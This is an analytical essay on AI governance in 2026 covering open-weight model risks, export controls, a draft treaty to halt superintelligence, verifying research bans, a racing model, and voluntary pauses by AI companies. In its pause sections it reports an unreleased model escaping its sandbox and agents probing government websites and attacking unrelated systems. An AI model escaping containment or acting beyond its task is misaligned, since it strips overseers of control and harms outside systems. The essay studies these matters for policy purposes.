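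Open models can have commercial advantages over closed ones. According to the UK AI Security Institute, tasks that both models reliably solved cost $6.12 each with the open GLM-5.2 and $15.17 each with the closed Claude Opus 4.6, at the developers' advertised prices. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. It also gets a model that no supplier can change or withdraw, whereas customers of Fable 5 lost access to it for 18 days in June.

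An open model can give governments and small communities independence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released all of it, including its data. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava diseases with a model that runs on their phones without a signal.

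None of these examples comes near the frontier of hacking or virology. They are good reasons not to restrict open models in general, but weak reasons to publish the most dangerous ones. Competition is a stronger argument for publishing those, because customers will not leave a closed model for an open one that does much less. David Sacks and other critics worry that rules against open models would entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Whatever its motives, a company that sells access to closed models gains when its free competitors face restrictions.

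### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

The clearest evidence of harm concerns image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Once developers publish a model's weights, they can't block requests for such material or report the people who make them, as developers of closed models can.

In cybersecurity, the evidence changed quickly. In October, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, noting that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and that he saw little public evidence of unusual damage. Then came a wave of serious software flaws and reported break-ins that some called "Black October". At the end of the month, in *Was I wrong about open models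 & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for a period of expensive and hurried repairs.

In early November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still described a rise in attacks mostly as something to come. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using automated frameworks, originally meant to test a company's defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.

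The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* advises organisations to follow good security practice, which the agency judged would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited was new. This supports investment in resilience, but many organisations have neglected the same advice for years, and attackers who can test every system with little effort will find the neglected ones sooner.

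It is harder to say how much of the rise comes from open models. Illegal resellers supply closed models too, so some of these attacks would have happened even if nobody had ever published weights. Investigators have named an open model in a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the attacker used an automated testing tool with a DeepSeek model. Even in that case, it is unclear whether the attacker would have failed without the model.

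The autumn's attacks are also weak evidence about biology, where defences take far longer to prepare. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet seen catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but that this did not prove the models were safe.

### What governments can still restrict

A government cannot recall published weights, and American export rules generally do not cover information that is already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints. For models not yet built, these include advanced chips and access to closed models that a rival can learn from.

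Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours restrictions at both points. In July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models, he wrote in a company statement that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop criminals, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

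Amodei wants to stop sales of powerful chips to China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He worries most about an authoritarian government having the strongest AI, and he notes that such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and never publish it. Chip controls address that danger directly, but they help against criminals only by delaying models that a foreign company might later publish. Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month gap suggests that the delay is short, though Amodei would answer that smuggling and distillation have shortened it.

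Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei agreed that open models widen access and give customers more control, but he disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence takes years. Neither side can establish its general claim, because whether broad access favours defenders depends on the field. Amodei's proposal to test models before release at least allows for different answers for different capabilities.

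According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September. In November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party proposed narrower limits, recommending that Chinese models be barred from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They had investigated how Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor used such models, and they compared the trend to the spread of cheap Chinese telecoms equipment. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. A model would be harder to find than a radio on a tower, because a supplier can rename it and build it into another product.

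The rule for federal contractors is a reasonable way to protect government systems from a model whose training nobody in Washington can inspect, because it controls which models particular organisations run. The chairmen also warn that Zhipu has made powerful hacking abilities available to everyone, but the rule has no effect on hackers. That danger comes from the spread of the technology, which the rule leaves unchanged, so it is not a reason to support the rule.

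The chairmen also want a competitive American alternative. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The best American open model in December was Amazon's Ergo. Raschka placed it 177 days behind the leading closed models, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

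An American model with carefully filtered training data could give honest companies a safer product to build on. As long as it trailed the best Chinese models at hacking and biology, it would add little to what attackers can already download. But companies chose Chinese models partly for their near-frontier performance, so an American model would have to catch up to replace them. If it also caught up in dangerous fields, it would become another source of the capability the chairmen fear.

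Mandatory testing would deal with that problem if testers examined altered versions of a model and a government could forbid its publication when they found too much danger. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. He thinks Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten China too. Without that cooperation, the United States could stop an American company from publishing a model, but Americans could still download an equally capable one from China.

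## Proposals to halt or slow the most advanced AI

Testing a model before release is too late if the model escapes during training. Some researchers therefore want to stop developers from creating the most dangerous models at all. They worry mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed, but the statement did not set out how governments would enforce a prohibition. A month later, researchers at MIRI tried to address this with a draft treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent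 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

### What the draft treaty forbids

The United States and China would lead the coalition, because most frontier developers are in those two countries. Members would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone within their borders build it. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the number of calculations used in training.

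| Calculations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions |
| More than 10^23 of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 calculations to train, three times the maximum, and California's SB 1047 would have applied only above 10^26. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them on a large scale.

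To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared data centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would need about a week to perform 10^22 calculations and two years to perform 10^24, so the owner of a small hidden cluster could not finish a forbidden training run quickly.

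The draft also bans research into better training methods, though Scher and colleagues say banning research is normally a bad idea. They rely on an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 calculations, which needs no approval, could match one of 10^24 today. If the ban slowed progress to a tenth of its usual speed, this would take about 42 years. A halt meant to last decades therefore depends on the research ban at least as much as on controlling chips.

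Members would respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but those strikes left inspectors unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre could likewise leave inspectors unable to account for a model if the developer had already copied it elsewhere. A country could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters first.

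Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, end the American lead and give governments powers they could abuse. They answer that an uncontrolled race could leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever built. They also accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign.

### Who would decide that superintelligence is safe

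Both the statement and the treaty would halt a technology until people know how to control it. That knowledge alone would not justify ending the halt, because some developers might not use it.

The treaty proposal partly avoids this by suggesting that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of success and agree that their methods work, and once there are strong controls on misuse and spread. A single, internationally monitored project would then develop superintelligence cautiously. The October statement has no condition about spread, although the public could withhold support until it was satisfied on that point.

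Under the draft, governments would judge when the halt could end. Any change to the treaty would need the unanimous agreement of an executive council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep the halt in place after the other was satisfied that it could end. Either could also block a tighter computing limit, since emergency changes would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. The draft leaves the exact conditions for ending the halt open to debate.

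If ending the halt required a scientific consensus, someone would have to decide whose opinion counts and how much agreement is enough, so the test would be less neutral than it sounds. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. One government could point to the majority who gave lower odds, and another could reasonably say that no consensus exists. Many of the best-informed experts also work for companies that would profit from ending the halt.

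The evidence would be indirect too, because researchers would have to judge a superintelligence from experiments on weaker systems. If the judges demanded certainty, Großmann's objection would apply and the halt might never end. It would be better to settle the tests, the judges and the acceptable level of risk before the halt began, when no country knew which choices would favour it.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A fixed date avoids the need to judge when the delay should end, but there is no guarantee that researchers will have learned to control superintelligence by then. The group also wanted to spread power across more companies and countries, so its plan would slow the technology without restricting it to a few of them.

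### Checking that nobody is doing the research

Inspectors can check limits on training more easily than limits on research, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judged that governments could already track chip shipments, inspect data centres and confirm that a chip factory had shut down. Neither chips that report their own location nor automated systems for auditing AI developers existed yet, even as working prototypes. Most of the halt plans they examined depend on at least one tool at this early stage. A ban on making new advanced chips would be simpler to check, because rivals could monitor the factories by satellite.

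Research needs much less equipment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power for about half of the new methods in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty allows anyone to keep 16 H100s' worth without monitoring. Scher lists 28 measures that could help verify restrictions on research, from rewards for whistleblowers to sting operations.

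Many methods that work on a small model fail on a large one, so a secret project would probably need a large cluster at some point. Scher wants inspectors to look for unfamiliar methods in the code of every training run on declared clusters. Inspections would stop a secret project from using other people's large data centres, but not a government that had secretly built its own. He considers hidden data centres the most difficult problem.

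Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies offer the best chance of finding them. There are probably tens of thousands of relevant experts at most. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. The figure also applies only to people who obey the law, while the greatest danger comes from a government that breaks its promise.

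AI could make whistleblowing much less useful. Suppose each employee of a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 100 employees, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87%. If AI does most of the work and the project needs only five people, the chance falls to about 10%. Developers are already trying to automate their own research, so a halt agreed in a few years may be much harder to verify than one agreed now.

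Another weakness of the draft treaty is that a surprise inspection would require the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block the inspection of a suspicious site. The two countries would continue spying on each other, which would partly make up for this. Under the treaty banning chemical weapons, a country cannot refuse a surprise inspection, but Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one.

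Closer monitoring would make cheating harder, but officials could use it to suppress legitimate research or watch political opponents. Scher recommends automated checks that reveal only violations. Even these would require researchers to accept far more surveillance than they do now.

### A model of racing teams

A developer may understand the danger and still decide that it can't afford to slow down. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking less care. The model has five variables:

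- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum.
- **μ** is that maximum. The larger it is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- **s** is the care a team chooses to take, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI will be safe.
- **e** is enmity, from 0 to 1, or how much a team minds losing to another.

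The team with the highest value of c − s wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the level of enmity, while a catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 1, a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a catastrophe.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, and each knows the other's capability. If the leader chooses a care level of 0.2, the follower must drop to 0.1 to catch up. Winning would then be worth 0.1 to the follower. Losing is also worth 0.1, which is half of the leader's 0.2 chance of a safe result, so the follower gains nothing by taking less care to win. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, the follower could win with a care level of almost 0.2, which is worth more than the 0.15 it would get from losing. The leader therefore can't choose a care level above 0.2 without giving the follower a reason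 to undercut it, so the risk of catastrophe is 80%.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's care equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A third team with a capability of 0.35 would halve the lead and raise the risk to 90%, while one with a capability of 0.2 would be too far behind to affect the risk. If enmity between the original two teams fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the leader could take full care and the risk would disappear, even with the same number of teams and the same lead.

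The effect of information is more surprising. The table gives the average risk when μ and e are both 0.5.

| What each team knows | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

The risk here is lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team takes fewer safety precautions if it knows that it is weak or that the race is close. But knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, since a team that knows it is far ahead can be careful. Extra teams usually raise the risk by shrinking the leader's advantage. They can lower it when enmity is very low and teams know only their own capability, because the winner of a larger field is likely to be more capable, and a more capable team takes more care.

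The model therefore supports letting outsiders verify how careful a developer is, but it also gives a reason to be cautious about publishing how close each developer is to winning. Sharing the benefits of AI could also make a race safer by making defeat less bad for the losers.

These conclusions depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the race has one winner and that only the winner's care affects the outcome. It also assumes that once a safe AI exists, nobody else's AI matters, which is close to assuming that the winner performs a pivotal act. In the model, care always slows a team down, though in practice a more reliable AI may also sell better. The teams choose their level of care once and cannot make binding agreements, whereas real companies release many AI systems, adjust to what others do and answer to governments. The model explains why competition can make sensible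 developers careless, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### Pauses by one company

Anthropic published the post *When AI Builds Itself* on 4 June 2026, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but argued that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who leads. Quartz reports that Anthropic thought a credible slowdown required several leading laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped too. The company warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

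Anthropic has a financial interest in this argument, because a joint pause would preserve its position, while it could lose customers by pausing alone. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier. The argument is still sound for a long pause but weaker for a short one, because a company that is three months ahead can stop for two months and still be in front.

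OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused again in September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the second pause in three months. OpenAI resumed training after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company could stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

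Between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

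1. Each company gives independent evaluators roughly the same access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that within a day the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with the call to slow down. This suggests that one company can influence its rivals without first giving up its lead, although public agreement requires little of them.

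On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next large training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay would last at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

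The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates with wide ranges. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model, so its results do not independently confirm those estimates.

| Measure | Source | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
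|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

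The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even a one-week gain would be a small fraction of the six-week delay. The shorter waiting period gains more because it applies to every new AI model. Its effect is still limited, since researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

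These estimates measure how much later dangerous AI arrives, not how well the company can control it when it does. Six weeks may be enough to repair a sandbox, restrict staff access or test a way to stop a runaway job. If that work cut the chance of a serious escape from 2% to 1%, the company's own systems would be safer even if dangerous capabilities arrived only three days later and no rival slowed down. A pause also gives staff practice in stopping a project that is expensive to interrupt.

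OpenAI's pauses are better evidence for this benefit than Anthropic's delay because they ended with specific changes to containment. A pause without such changes would achieve much less, though nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how much its changes reduced the risk.

### The claim that others will build it anyway

Developers often justify their work by saying that if they do not build powerful AI, somebody worse will. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has given roughly this reason for his own part in the race. This reasoning moves from a failure to stop a technology from spreading to the conclusion that a particular company should build its own system. That conclusion is unjustified unless the company can also show that its participation makes the outcome safer.

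A careful company that builds its own AI adds to the total risk if it does nothing to reduce the risk from a rival's. Suppose a rival will build an AI with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the careful company builds one with a 2% chance. If both systems exist and fail independently, the total risk rises from 10% to nearly 12%.

The company's participation would help if it reduced the rival's risk enough to make up for the company's own. In this example, the rival's risk would have to fall from 10% to about 8%. With five such rivals, a much smaller reduction for each would be enough. If the company's methods cut each rival's risk from 10% to 9%, the total would fall from about 41% to 39%, even after adding the company's own 2%.

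The best case for a safety-focused company to keep building frontier AI resembles the one Amodei makes. He thinks a company at the frontier can invent safety methods for others to copy, attract people who care about safety and push competitors to improve. He calls this a "race to the top" and says he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Several companies can already build powerful AI, so one company staying out will not prevent the technology. A company that stops making frontier models may also find it harder to learn how they fail or to be heard when governments write the rules.

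The argument is weaker if the company makes its rivals hurry. In the example with one rival, if competition raises the rival's risk from 10% to 12%, the total reaches almost 14%. In the racing model, a new team close to the leader also reduces how careful the leader can be without losing its lead. If five companies join because each sincerely believes it is the most careful, at most one of them can be right, and all five have increased the competition.

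Amodei also argues for continuing on the grounds that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is a strong reason if the main danger is misuse, because a dictatorship might use an obedient AI to dominate other countries, but a much weaker one if the main danger is loss of control. A democracy that built AI first could also lose control of it and cause a catastrophe, and would be no less likely to do so than a dictatorship unless it took more care.

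The premise that others will build it anyway is also partly a political prediction that a government can test. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They conclude that the halt has to be global, not that the United States should race. Lifland proposes that the United States pause its AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to continue, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

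A government is better placed to follow this plan than a company because it can stop all its own developers and negotiate with other states. China might use the talks to catch up. That risk grows with the length of the pause and shrinks if the United States has a larger lead or can quickly tell whether China has stopped too. The United States' short lead is a good reason to limit a pause before an agreement, but an agreement may still be possible.

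Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Rivals could still be building AI then, so his case for building it can't rest on their behaviour alone. It also depends on Anthropic's ability to control its own systems, which requires separate evidence. A voluntary promise to stop offers limited protection. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic had already weakened an earlier pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous.

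### Time to study and models to study

Control research needs time and models capable enough to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception. He compares studying them for alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that by 2026 models had become useful to study, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

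This is a good argument against having stopped in 2023, but developers could make it at every stage, because the next generation of models will always reveal something that the current one can't. At some point a model will be too dangerous to be worth studying, and nobody knows where that point is. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver needs to stop the car, not slow down a little.

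The comparison is fair if researchers learn nothing during the slowdown. Slowing down has some value if they can use the time to foresee the danger before they reach it. Waiting 14 days between models is unlikely to give them enough time to understand one model before they use it to build the next.

During a halt, researchers could still look for deception in existing models, study their internal workings and test better ways to contain them. If the halt applied to everyone, they could do this without worrying that a competitor was getting ahead. The halt would probably help control research a great deal in the first few years, because developers have released models faster than anyone has understood them.

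The benefit would shrink as researchers learned what they could from those models. Some failures may appear only in more capable systems, and a method that works on today's models may not work on a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reply that building more capable models to help with alignment research is also risky, because early versions may not be able to solve the problem or may not be safe enough to trust with it.

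The terms of a halt therefore affect control research. The draft treaty allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but it restricts larger training runs to listed methods and limits further training of existing models. Some alignment research involves inventing new ways to train a model, so the treaty could block part of the research that is meant to allow the halt to end. Inspectors could approve such experiments in secure laboratories, but many of the techniques would also make AI more capable. A wider exception would speed up control research but also give a dishonest government more opportunity to hide forbidden work.
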